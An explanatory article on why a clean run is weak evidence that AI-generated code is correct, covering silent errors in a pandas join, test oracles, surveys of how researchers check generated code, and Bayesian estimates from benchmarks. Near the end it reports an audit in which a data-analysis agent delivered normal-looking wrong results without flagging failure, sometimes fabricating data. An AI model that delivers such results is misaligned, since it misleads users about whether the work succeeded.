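# Judging AI-generated code by whether it runs

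## What it means for code to run, to pass tests and to be correct

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out exactly as written. People used to write those instructions in a programming language such as Python. AI systems now write them from a request in ordinary English. The more independent systems, called coding agents, also edit files, run commands and report back with little supervision. The person who made the request still has to decide whether to use the result.

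The easiest way to judge AI-generated code is to run it and watch what happens. Many people who get code from an AI rely on a clean run, which is an execution that finishes without an error message or a crash. They want to know whether the code is correct, meaning that it does what they need on all the inputs that matter, including those they never tried. Seeing a clean run takes seconds, while establishing correctness can take days and is sometimes impossible. People therefore use a clean run as a proxy, or easily observed substitute, for correctness. How good a proxy is it, and what should they add to it?

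Several of the 24 studies that Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün reviewed in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) distinguish between "validity" and "functional correctness". In these studies, code is valid if it is well-formed or executes, and functionally correct if it does what its user intended.

### Two orders and a total of $250

Suppose a shop has two orders, $100 from customer A and $50 from customer B. The owner asks an AI for a program that attaches each customer's address to the orders and reports the revenue. The AI replies with a few lines that use pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

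```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.DataFrame({"customer": ["A", "B"],
                       "amount": [100, 50]})
addresses = pd.DataFrame({"customer": ["A", "A", "B"],
                          "city": ["Leeds", "York", "Bath"]})

report = orders.merge(addresses, on="customer")
print(report["amount"].sum())
```

The first statements load pandas and build the two tables. The address table lists customer A twice, perhaps because A moved house. The `merge` line matches each order to the address rows with the same customer and produces one row per match. A's single order has two matches, so it appears twice in the result.

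| customer | amount | city |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Leeds |
| A | 100 | York |
| B | 50 | Bath |

The last line adds up the amounts and prints 250, but the shop took $150. No error message appears because a join normally repeats a row for every match. In an example in the pandas documentation, a value that occurs twice in each of two tables produces four rows.

Larger systems have the same fault. Karayannidis (2026), in *Pipeline Denotational Design*, describes a report that joins a revenue table, with one row per customer, sales channel and date, to a table of units sold, with one row per customer, product and date. If a customer buys three products through two channels on one day, the join yields six rows, which triples that day's revenue and doubles the units. A benchmark task in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) called for the average of a geomagnetic index over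 three files of 8,760 hourly readings each. The files had no header row, so pandas used the first row of readings as column names, and the merge that followed inflated the table 260-fold without raising an error. A separate monitor caught the problem because it flagged any table that grew more than fivefold. The size of the answer might not have revealed the error, since repeated rows don't necessarily raise an average as they do a sum.

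### What can go wrong, and what a clean run rules out

In the LibreTexts textbook chapter *What Is Debugging?*, Allen Downey divides program errors into syntax, runtime and semantic errors. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the language. If the revenue program is missing its final bracket, Python prints an error message without executing any of the code. A runtime error appears only while the program is running. If "amount" is misspelled in the last line, Python builds both tables, joins them and then stops with a column-not-found error.

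A clean run rules out syntax errors in the file, because Python checks the grammar of the whole file before running it. It rules out runtime errors only along the path the program took in that run. For example, if the lines that handle refunds contained a misspelled variable name, Python would not reach it until the first refund came in, and every run before then would be clean.

A program with a semantic error runs to the end but does something other than what its author wanted. The $250 is an example. It is also a silent error, a fault that produces a plausible but wrong result with no sign of failure.

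Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, counted silent errors in programs written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The model wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and attempted the whole set three times in each condition. When it had only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 71 of its 90 programs ran, and 46 of those 71 were silently wrong. When it also had a description of the dataset and could retry up to twice after a failure, using the error messages, all 90 programs ran and 21 were silently wrong. Necula classed 15 of those 21 as having the wrong shape of result or the wrong unit, which an attentive reader might spot more readily than a wrong number. Since every program in the second condition ran, whether a program ran could not help distinguish the correct ones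 from the incorrect ones.

Code can also be right on the inputs someone tried and wrong on others. If the address table lists each customer once, the revenue program correctly prints 150, and its totals stay correct until a customer has a second address. Small trial data tends to have only one row per customer. In Karayannidis's sales report, when a customer has one channel and one product, the join matches one row to one row, and the figures look fine until the report runs on real data.

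The revenue program has a second fault that the owner's data does not trigger. By default, `merge` keeps only the customers that appear in both tables, so it drops any order from a customer with no address. Suppose there is a third order, for $100, from customer C, who has no address on file. The true revenue is now $250, and the program also prints 250, because counting A twice adds $100 and dropping C's order subtracts $100. An owner who knew the right total would accept the program despite its two faults.

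Programmers look for such faults with tests. A test pairs an input with the result the program should give, and a test suite is a stored set of tests that a computer runs automatically. A test with the original two orders, A's double listing and an expected result of 150 would reveal the fault in the revenue program. The program would still pass a test with one address per customer, as well as the one with customer C. The evidence a passed test suite gives that a program is correct therefore depends on which inputs the suite's author thought of.

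Even a simple function can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Tests can therefore reveal bugs but cannot establish that none remain, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in a line Karayannidis cites. A mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs, as Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization*, but it needs an exact statement of what the program should do.

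The statement of what a program should do may be wrong or missing, in which case the program can do exactly what the user asked for without doing what the user needed. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. One reader would keep a single copy of each number, turning 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would drop every number that occurs more than once, leaving 1, 3, 4.

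Suppose the shop owner notices that A appears twice and asks the AI to remove duplicates from the address table before the join. If the new code keeps one row per customer, the program prints 150. If it deletes every customer listed more than once, A has no address left, so the join drops A's order and the program prints 50. If it deletes only rows that match in every column, both of A's rows remain because their cities differ, and the program still prints 250. All three versions are defensible readings of the request, and all three run without errors.

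Necula found the same problem in scoring a benchmark. In the first run, the instructions did not specify whether to give a unit as a Eurostat code or in words, or how to label the entries of a ranking. The scoring program accepted only one form of each, so it marked down answers with the right data and figures. When the model was given a dataset description and error messages, its measured success rate was 23.4 percentage points lower with these instructions than with complete ones.

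*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) defines a program p as correct if and only if p ∈ U, where U is the set of all programs that would satisfy the user. But the user describes U only in a sentence or two of English, and only the user can say whether a more exact specification captures what that description meant.

### The test oracle, and why it is often missing

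A test needs an expected result, and somebody has to supply it. Software engineers call the source of that result a test oracle. Mental arithmetic is enough for two orders, and a calendar is enough for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. But for most real programs, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) points out, nobody knows the right answers in advance and working them out by hand is laborious, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

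One shortcut is to run the program once and store its output as the expected result. Software engineers do this deliberately to detect whether a later change has altered the program's behaviour. This method cannot detect a fault that is already there, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes. With the revenue program, 250 would be stored as the right answer, and the test would fail after someone repaired the join.

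In her classic paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if determining the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Her main example is a program written to find an answer that its author doesn't already know. Others are non-testable because they produce too much output for anyone to check all of it.

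Scientists often work under these conditions. In *Testing Scientific Software*, Kanewala and Bieman (2018) reviewed 62 studies from before 2013, when people wrote the code themselves, and found several reasons why researchers lack an oracle. A simulation may be the only way to get the number it produces. If the scientific model is uncertain, an input may have no single right answer. In exploratory work the requirements are unclear at the start, so there is no description of the right behaviour to test against. Because numerical calculations involve rounding, researchers must also decide how far a result may be from the expected value and still count as right.

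Kanewala and Bieman collected examples of the consequences of silent errors. Several software packages for geoscientists gave reasonable yet essentially different results. Some researchers thought they needed to revise their physics, then traced the problem to a small fault in the code. Others had to retract published papers. An analyst who asks an AI for a program to find last year's revenue by region faces a similar risk on a smaller scale.

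*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines terms that help describe what sort of evidence a clean run is. It treats an oracle D as a function that takes a record, a, of a program's inputs and outputs, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false otherwise. It compares D with an imaginary perfect oracle G, the "ground truth", which nobody has except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, or D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is right, or G(a) ⇒ D(a).

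Watching for a crash is also an oracle. Barr and colleagues call it an implicit oracle because it relies on the general knowledge that crashes are nearly always faults. It requires no understanding of the program's subject and works on almost any code, which probably explains much of its appeal. In their terms, it is nearly complete, since correct programs seldom crash, but far from sound, since it accepts wrong results such as the $250.

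Sometimes a program should stop with an error. The pandas `merge` function has a setting, `validate="many_to_one"`, which checks that each customer appears only once in the right-hand table. It is off by default. *Validating a merge*, a page from a data science textbook, advises deciding beforehand how many matches each row should have and using this setting to test the assumption. With the setting on, the revenue program stops at A's second address and prints an error message. Anyone who judged the two versions by whether they ran would reject the version with the check and keep the one that prints 250.

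The `validate` setting is a partial oracle, because it can detect one kind of wrong behaviour without knowing the right total. Programmers also have other partial oracles, such as assertions and metamorphic relations. An assertion is a condition that must hold, for instance that the amounts add up to the same total before and after the join. This check would catch the original $250 total but not the error in the customer C case, where the totals match by accident. A metamorphic relation compares two related runs. Recording another address for A should leave revenue unchanged, but the program's total would rise by $100, with or without customer C. Weyuker also described what she called a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task. Any disagreement between the two programs points to a fault in at least one of them.

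Barr and colleagues observe that when nothing of this kind is available, a person has to judge the output using informal expectations and knowledge of the subject. A shop owner who remembers two modest orders may well question a total of $250, but someone who asked for the program because they had no idea of the total has nothing to compare it with.

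## How people say they check generated code

Researchers who program often have no reliable way to tell whether a program's output is correct, and many now get their code from an AI. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) studied how these researchers decide whether to accept that code. They surveyed researchers who write code in July and August 2025. Respondents who used AI for coding each described one real task: what they were trying to achieve, how they used the tool and how they determined whether its output was acceptable.

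The survey produced 527 such accounts. Nearly all the respondents were in the United States, most were at universities, and about 40% were student research assistants. The median respondent had been programming for six years, and 84% programmed at least once a week. About 62% named ChatGPT as their main tool, and most did not use coding agents.

Respondents answered in their own words, without a list of checks to choose from. They could not tick a check because it sounded responsible, but they may also have left out checks that seemed too routine to mention. O'Brien and her co-authors labelled each check they found in the answers, and one account could receive several labels. They set aside 21 accounts that were too vague to label, which left 506.

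| Reported check | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output (other than plots) | 114 | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot or other visual output | 82 | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Comparing with an earlier or known result | 38 | 7.5% |
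| Asking the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Running a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
| Review by a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
| Working out the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asking a second AI | 2 | 0.4% |

About half the accounts (249) contained a single check. Another 176 contained two, and 45 contained three or more.

Test suites are rare in the table, but elsewhere in the survey 28.7% of respondents said they regularly use unit tests (small automated tests of individual functions), and 33.6% said they regularly use code review. O'Brien and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figure of about 3% as the share of scientists who test their code. A quick plot or a table for exploring data may not justify the work of writing tests, and some respondents may have run tests without saying so.

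### What "I ran it" covers

The label behind the 52.8% figure is much broader than the belief that code is correct if it runs. It is defined as running the code by hand and checking that no error appears, but O'Brien and colleagues also applied it to phrases such as "I tested the suggestion", unless the respondent clearly meant a test suite. They did this because scientists seldom use automated tests and usually seemed to mean that they had run the code themselves.

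As a result, the label covers very different amounts of evidence. One respondent judged a statistical program by "If it works without bugs or not". Another made two small files of mock data "for which the answer was easily determined" and ran the code on them. Only the second respondent had a test oracle, meaning a known answer to compare the result with. In many such accounts, O'Brien and her co-authors could not tell whether the person had made this comparison or had looked only for an error message.

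The 52.8% figure also undercounts the respondents who ran their code, because the coders labelled only what each respondent explicitly reported. Someone who wrote that they had looked at a plot got the label for plots but not the one for running, even though somebody had to run the code to produce the plot. Fewer than 52.8%, however, stopped checking once the code ran without an error.

Accounts in which people reported no check other than running the code are closer to judging code by whether it runs. O'Brien and colleagues count these accounts for four kinds of task.

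| Task | Accounts | Running was the only check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 88 | 31 | 35% |
| Data handling | 121 | 26 | 21% |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 7 | 13% |
| Mathematical or scientific computing | 59 | 7 | 12% |

Even these figures are imprecise, because someone who wrote only "I ran it" may also have compared the output with what they expected. The differences between tasks are still informative.

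To debug code, the typical respondent pasted an error message into the AI tool, asked for a fix and ran the code again. Respondents naturally checked whether the message was gone, since that was the problem they had set out to solve, but a bad fix can also remove it. Suppose the shop's revenue program includes the `validate` setting and stops at customer A's second address. An AI could get rid of the message by correcting the address table or by deleting the setting, but deleting the setting brings back the $250. O'Brien and her co-authors could not tell from the accounts whether respondents were making harmless repairs to syntax or changing things until the error went away.

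A clean run is the weakest evidence of correctness when code handles data, since a table with duplicated or missing rows can look much like a correct one. One respondent was doing "a somewhat complicated join on two dataframes", the same type of operation that counted A's order twice. About half the data-handling accounts described more than one check. Some respondents said what they had looked for, such as whether the program had loaded the full range of dates, or whether the values it had filled in for missing data resembled the others in the same column. Others wrote only that they had been "eyeballing the result".

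Respondents with mathematical tasks relied on a run alone less often, and 34 of the 59 accounts combined several checks. They compared results with textbook examples, published values or the output of an earlier version of the program. One worked out a few electrical current balances by hand. In statistics, one respondent tried the code on a smaller dataset for which they already knew the regression result, and another looked for asymmetry in a matrix that should have been symmetric. These fields probably offer more known answers to check against than data handling does, since a textbook may contain the solution to a standard equation but won't contain the correct result of joining two particular spreadsheets.

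Respondents usually checked plots by looking at them, which they reported doing in 56 of 100 accounts. Several treated that as sufficient, and one called a figure "literally visually validated". O'Brien and colleagues say this may be the right amount of checking for a change of colour or line thickness.

Checks can be sorted by whether their evidence comes from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. Running the code, looking at its output and asking the same AI for an explanation all stay inside that exchange. A hand calculation, a reference program or a colleague provides evidence that is at least partly independent. This distinction is more useful than one between formal and informal checks, but respondents' descriptions do not always show which kind of check they made. The respondent with the mock files said they "ran the code", but they also compared the output with their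 own answers. The distinction depends on where the expected result came from, which few respondents reported.

These findings rest on people's own accounts of how carefully they checked code. Some may have exaggerated their care, while others wrote briefly and left things out. Each person described a single task, which may not be typical even of their own work. One respondent admitted that the longer and more complicated a task becomes, "the more I resort to just running the code". Another, who usually reviewed the code only after seeing that it worked, concluded, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

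Labelling the accounts took some judgement, so the percentages are approximate. After refining the labels, the three authors independently labelled 25 accounts and reached an agreement of 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One author then labelled most of the remaining accounts. The gap between running code and using a test suite is still far too large for labelling errors to explain.

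### Confidence did not follow the checks

O'Brien and colleagues found little sign that experienced programmers check generated code more, or differently, than less experienced ones. Respondents who reported any of the five most common checks had about as much programming experience as those who didn't. The number of checks respondents reported also had almost no correlation with experience (r = −.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship). The respondents already knew how to program, so this result does not extend to novices, whom other researchers have observed accepting generated code without checking it.

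Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could evaluate the tool's output. Confidence in doing the task alone rose with experience (r = .28), as did confidence in evaluating the output, though less strongly (r = .17). Confidence in the tool was essentially unrelated to experience (r = −.01). On average, respondents with less than about four years of experience were more confident in the tool than in themselves, while the reverse was true of those with more experience.

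The number of checks respondents reported was almost unrelated to their confidence in evaluating the output (r = .05). Knowing which of the five most common checks they had used did not improve predictions of confidence based on experience alone. Respondents who reported reading the code rated their confidence at 4.27 on average, compared with 4.09 for those who did not, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

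Confidence in evaluating the output was more closely related to confidence in the tool (r = .33) and to confidence in doing the task alone (r = .30). Neither relationship is strong, and confidence in the tool accounts for about a ninth of the variation. The second relationship is easy to understand, since someone who could have written the program is better placed to judge it. The first is harder to justify, because a good tool makes correct code more likely but does not make its user a better judge of code.

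O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations and cannot decide between them. The accounts may be too sketchy to reveal a real relationship, especially if people did checks they didn't report. Or trust in the tool may partly replace checking. The second explanation would fit a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical evaluation of its output. Confidence in oneself and confidence in the tool were uncorrelated (r = .02), which counts against a third explanation, that easy tasks raise all the ratings at once.

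People showed some awareness of which tasks are hard to judge. They were less confident evaluating the output for debugging than for other tasks (an average of 3.86 against 4.19) and more confident for plots (4.32 against 4.07). Debugging was also the task for which they most often reported running the code and nothing else. Their average confidence in debugging was still well above the midpoint of the scale, so doubt evidently did not stop many of them from accepting the fix.

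### Two ways of using Copilot

Research on how programmers check AI suggestions began soon after the release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. As a programmer typed, Copilot showed a suggested continuation in grey, which the programmer could accept with the Tab key. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people use it on tasks such as building a chat program and plotting a sequence of numbers, and asked them to talk through what they were doing. This let the researchers see the checks happen instead of relying on what people remembered. Fifteen of the 20 participants came from academia and 5 from industry, so this is only partly a study of professional developers.

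Barke and her co-authors found that people used Copilot in two modes. In acceleration mode, programmers already knew what they wanted to write and used Copilot to write it faster. They judged suggestions at a glance by "pattern matching", looking for the function names, variable names or control structures they expected and rejecting suggestions that lacked them. One participant trusted a suggestion more the closer it came to their mental picture of the code. Another accepted a call to a function named `handshake`, checked and found that no such function existed, and put in the right name, apparently without losing concentration.

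In exploration mode, programmers did not know how to proceed and used Copilot to find an approach. They checked its suggestions more deliberately, most often by reading them. They also looked up unfamiliar functions in the documentation and ran the code. To test a function that pairs neighbouring letters, one participant ran it on the string "helloworld". Another wrote test cases for a function that generates Fibonacci numbers. Some relied on static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, for instance to detect where a function receives text but needs a number. The rules of the Rust language allow such tools to detect many mistakes. One participant writing in Rust never ran their program because the tool was already reporting errors in the background.

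Barke and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that people spent a larger share of their checking time running code in the quick mode than in the careful one. They suggest that people in the careful mode are still exploring, so their code is often too incomplete to run, and that careful reading takes so long that it leaves a smaller share of the time for everything else. So how much someone runs their code doesn't reliably show how carefully they check it.

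The quick mode was also less careless than it sounds, because a programmer who has already worked out what a line should be can compare the suggestion with an expectation formed without the AI's help. Someone who is exploring has no such expectation and may look for something else to check against. One participant, who had never used Python's library for network connections, looked through several suggestions, saw that they all called the same method and accepted the first. "I'm pretty confident," the participant said, reasoning that Copilot had evidently been trained on enough examples of the pattern. But the suggestions all came from one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between Weyuker's independently written programs would be.

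Running the code did not always help even when it revealed a fault. Copilot gave one undergraduate a line that opened a file for reading only, and the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The student could not find the cause, spent a long time on an unrelated repair and never finished the task.

### What a check costs in time

Programmers adopt these tools largely to save time, which discourages slow checks. In January 2023, Liang, Yang and Myers invited 10,530 GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI programming assistants to take a survey (*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, 2023). Of those invited, 410 (about 4%) responded, and 203 of them said they worked as software engineers. Among respondents who used an assistant at least monthly, 86% cited autocompletion as an important reason for using it, 76% cited finishing tasks faster, 68%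 cited not having to go online to recall syntax, and only 36% cited finding edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs tend to fail.

A one-minute check defeats the purpose of a suggestion meant to save ten seconds of typing. A glance takes almost no time, and programmers seem to have rejected many suggestions that way. Liang and colleagues cite measurements by Ziegler and colleagues in which developers accepted only 23% to 29% of Copilot's suggestions in three common languages. When respondents to Liang's survey gave up on generated code, the most common reasons were that it did the wrong thing or did not meet their requirements.

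Glancing at code is less useful when nobody has pictured it in advance, and reading it properly takes time. Citing earlier research, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is to finish the task. O'Brien and colleagues likewise cite evidence that people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to check. Their respondent who read less and ran more as the code became complicated is an example, because reading the code had become harder while running it still took about the same effort.

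Long and unfamiliar code probably needs the most checking, but it is also the code for which people are most tempted to rely on a clean run instead of other checks. Coding agents add to this temptation because they can produce more code than a person can comfortably read. They also offer new shortcuts, such as accepting the agent's own tests.

### Professional developers in 2025 and 2026

Määttä and colleagues are studying how software professionals check generated code. Their July 2026 paper is a registered report, a research plan made public before the results are in, and it contains no findings on this question. They had collected 163 survey responses in Finland between December 2025 and February 2026, including answers about how and when people check generated code, but will report the full results separately. They also plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals. In some interviews they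 will ask "why" repeatedly to find the value behind a habit, such as refusing to let an AI review AI-written code. One question they intend to study is what counts as careful enough when a deadline is near.

The annual developer surveys run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are much larger but less detailed. Stack Overflow designs, promotes and publishes the surveys itself, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells licences to its archive of programming knowledge, which it advertises as a way to "boost AI performance and trust". The respondents are also not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that people choose to take part, and that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the invitation.

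Stack Overflow's 2025 survey ran from May 29 to June 23 and drew 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow (2025) asked which problems people had encountered with AI tools, and 66% of the 31,476 who answered chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". Of those who answered, 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code takes more time, and 16.3% said it is hard to understand how or why the code works. Only 4% had encountered no problems.

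The 66% counts people who had met such code, however rarely, so it is not an error rate. Of those who answered, 23.5% said they did not use AI tools regularly. The wording does not separate code that crashed from code that ran and gave a wrong result. Most importantly, people can report only the faults they noticed. A developer who accepted the $250 and never found out it was wrong would have nothing to report, so the survey cannot measure how often users miss silent errors.

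In the same survey, 75.3% said that even if AI could do most coding tasks, they would still want to ask another person for help when they didn't trust its answer. In O'Brien's accounts, only 2% of researchers mentioned a colleague's review. The two groups differ, and the first was asked about a hypothetical future, while the second was asked about a task already finished. The answers are still compatible, since people may well ask a colleague when they distrust an answer, but a clean run may keep them from distrusting it.

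Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses and reported that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The two figures are not comparable because the answer options changed. In 2025, respondents chose from a scale running from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", while most of the 2026 options described conditions under which a person would trust the output.

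| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the total for the four answers that begin with "trust". A developer who accepts AI code only after checking it could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the first answer in 2026 without changing their mind.

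The answers to the new options still show that nearly half the respondents said they trust AI when its output is easy to verify, and only 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions. They also use AI for work in which easy verification can mislead. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 61% of those who develop with AI use it for debugging, the task in which the researchers in O'Brien's study most often relied only on running the code.

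To explain what developers mean by verifying, Stack Overflow points to another result from the survey, that 93% consider it at least somewhat important for an AI to cite its sources. A citation can help someone check a factual answer or find the documentation for a function, but it cannot establish that a program adds up a shop's revenue correctly. The question about trust did not define "verify", so a developer who runs the code once and sees no error could choose the same answer as one who works out the expected total by hand.

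## How much a clean run should raise confidence

A developer who runs a program once and sees no error should be somewhat more confident that it is correct. How much more depends on how often wrong programs also run cleanly.

Suppose an AI writes 100 programs for tasks of the same kind, and 80 of them are correct. A user who picks one at random should be 80% confident that it is correct before running it. If all 80 correct programs and 6 of the 20 wrong ones run cleanly, a clean run should raise that confidence to 93%, because 80 of the 86 programs that run cleanly are correct. If 18 of the wrong programs run cleanly instead of 6, a clean run should raise it only to 82%, because 80 of 98 are correct.

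To put this in general terms, let p be the chance that a program is correct before anyone runs it, and let s be the share of wrong programs that run cleanly anyway. A program that runs cleanly is either correct, which has probability p, or wrong but able to run, which has probability (1 − p)s. The chance that it is correct, given that it ran, is p divided by the sum of the two:

P(correct | clean run) = p / (p + (1 − p)s)

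This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. In the example, p is 0.8 and s is either 0.3 or 0.9.

The effect is easier to see in odds. Before the run, the odds that the program is correct are p to 1 − p, and a clean run multiplies them by 1/s. Odds of 4 to 1 become about 13 to 1 if s is 0.3, but only 4.4 to 1 if s is 0.9. If every wrong program runs cleanly, s is 1 and the odds don't change. The strength of the evidence therefore depends entirely on how often wrong programs run cleanly, which no one can learn from a single successful run.

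Rerunning a program on the same data normally adds no confidence that it is correct, because a wrong program that ran cleanly the first time will do so again.

The formula also holds only if correct programs always run cleanly. In practice, some stop because a library or a file is missing, and others are supposed to stop with an error. If c is the chance that a correct program runs cleanly, a clean run multiplies the odds that the program is correct by c/s instead of 1/s. When c is smaller than s, a clean run is evidence that the program is incorrect.

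### What changes when models stop writing code that crashes

Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that halt a program. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), 27% of GPT-4's attempts to write annotations for software that checks programs mathematically contained syntax errors, compared with 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that newer versions of a model typically produce fewer bugs, but that even larger models struggle with deeper reasoning about what code means.

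If an older model has p = 0.5 and s = 0.3, a clean run raises confidence in its code from 50% to 77%. If a newer model has p = 0.8 and s = 0.9, a clean run raises confidence only from 80% to 82%. The newer model is the better choice both before and after the run, but the run adds only 2 percentage points of confidence, compared with 27 for the older model. Someone who checks code by running it would therefore catch far fewer errors after switching to the newer model.

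When a new model crashes less often, the chance that a program is correct if it runs can rise or fall, depending on what happens to the programs that used to crash. Suppose that out of 100 programs, 60 are correct, 20 crash and 20 run but give wrong results. A program that runs then has a 75% chance of being correct. If a new model gets the 20 crashing programs right, that chance rises to 80%. If it only makes them run, with wrong results, the chance falls to 60%, even though the model is right as often as before. The crash rate drops from 20% to zero in both cases.

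In Necula's experiment with European statistics, p and s rose together. When Claude was given only the basic details, 28% of its programs were right and 46 of the 65 wrong ones ran (s = 0.71), so a clean run raised the chance that a program was right from 28% to 35%. With a description of the data and retries after errors, p rose to 77%, but every wrong program ran (s = 1), so a clean run did not raise that chance at all.

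### Values of s in a programming benchmark

Researchers seldom report s, but some publish enough detail to calculate it. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) had six models attempt 1,651 problems in the style of programming contests, in five languages, and ran each solution on 3 to 10 tests. They recorded whether each solution gave the right output, gave the wrong output, crashed, ran out of time or failed to compile. A program in a language such as Rust or C must be compiled, or translated as a whole into machine instructions, before it can run, and compiling fails if the program breaks the language's rules.

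In the table, s is the share of all failures in which the program ran and gave a wrong output. A run that exceeds the time limit does not count as clean, since a user would notice the timeout.

| Language | Model | Right output (p) | s | Right output, given a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Qwen2.5:14b | 38% | 0.55 | 53% |
| Python | Gemini-2.0-flash | 57% | 0.43 | 76% |
| Python | GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 0.77 | 75% |
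| Rust | Qwen2.5:14b | 24% | 0.22 | 59% |
| Rust | Gemini-2.0-flash | 55% | 0.40 | 75% |
| Rust | GPT-4.1-mini | 67% | 0.64 | 76% |

These figures are for single tests. They show how likely a program that ran cleanly on one input is to have produced the right output for that input. The chance that the program is right on every input is lower.

In Python, GPT-4.1-mini produced the right output much more often than Gemini-2.0-flash, but when their code ran cleanly, the two were about equally likely to be correct. A fifth of Gemini's Python results were timeouts, which a user can see, whereas most of GPT-4.1-mini's failures were wrong outputs. Gemini also had a lower s than the weaker Qwen2.5:14b in Python, so s does not always rise with a model's ability.

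For code written by Qwen2.5:14b, a clean run was somewhat better evidence of correctness in Rust than in Python. The model wrote worse code in Rust overall, and 42% of its Rust results were compilation failures. But when its code ran, the output was right more often in Rust (59%) than in Python (53%), because Rust's strict compiler had already rejected many of the bad programs.

How likely code is to be right after a clean run also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Nogueira and colleagues sorted the problems into four levels by the complexity of their known solutions. Across all languages, a clean run raised GPT-4.1-mini's chance of a right output from 83% to 86% on the easiest problems and from 37% to 47% on the hardest. Code that ran cleanly on the hardest problems was therefore still less likely to be right than code for the easiest problems that hadn't been run at all. All three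 models are well behind the best current ones, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages.

### An audit of 1,054 data-analysis tasks

Much of the code people ask AI to write is for analysing data, where a wrong program is especially likely to produce something that looks like an answer. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that takes a question in English, inspects a collection of files, and then writes and runs code to answer it. DS-STAR checks its own work repeatedly as it goes. On 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, it scored zero 580 times, and in 405 of those runs it delivered a normal-looking result without reporting any failure.

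An agent's user sees the final result but not each execution behind it, so a normal-looking result counts as a clean run here. In the audit, 405 of the 580 results that scored zero looked normal, so s is 0.70. DS-STAR scored above zero on the other 474 of the 1,054 tasks, so p is 45%. Of the 879 results that either scored above zero or looked normal despite scoring zero, 474, or 54%, scored above zero. A normal-looking result should therefore raise a user's estimate of the chance of a non-zero score from 45% to 54%.

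Yan and colleagues report a silent-error rate of 41.8%, which differs from the 70% because they divide the same 405 errors by a different total.

| The 405 silent errors as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that scored zero | 580 | 69.8% |
| Results that scored above zero or were silent errors | 879 | 46.1% |
| Runs that delivered a result | 970 | 41.8% |
| All tasks | 1,054 | 38.4% |

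The 970 runs exclude 84 that delivered nothing. They include 91 that scored zero but failed in some way other than a silent error, which is why 41.8% is lower than 46.1%. The 46.1% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to believe a plausible result.

Even 54% is too high an estimate of correctness, because a partly right answer can score above zero. DS-STAR's average score across the three benchmarks, weighted by number of tasks, was about 41%. A fully correct answer earns full marks, so at most about 41% of the answers, or roughly half of the normal-looking ones, can have been fully correct.

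Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one of five categories:

- selecting the wrong data or scope, the most common category, at 17.6% of delivered results
- transforming the data wrongly, at 12.4%
- calculating the wrong quantity
- presenting the output wrongly
- fabricating data or using data without support

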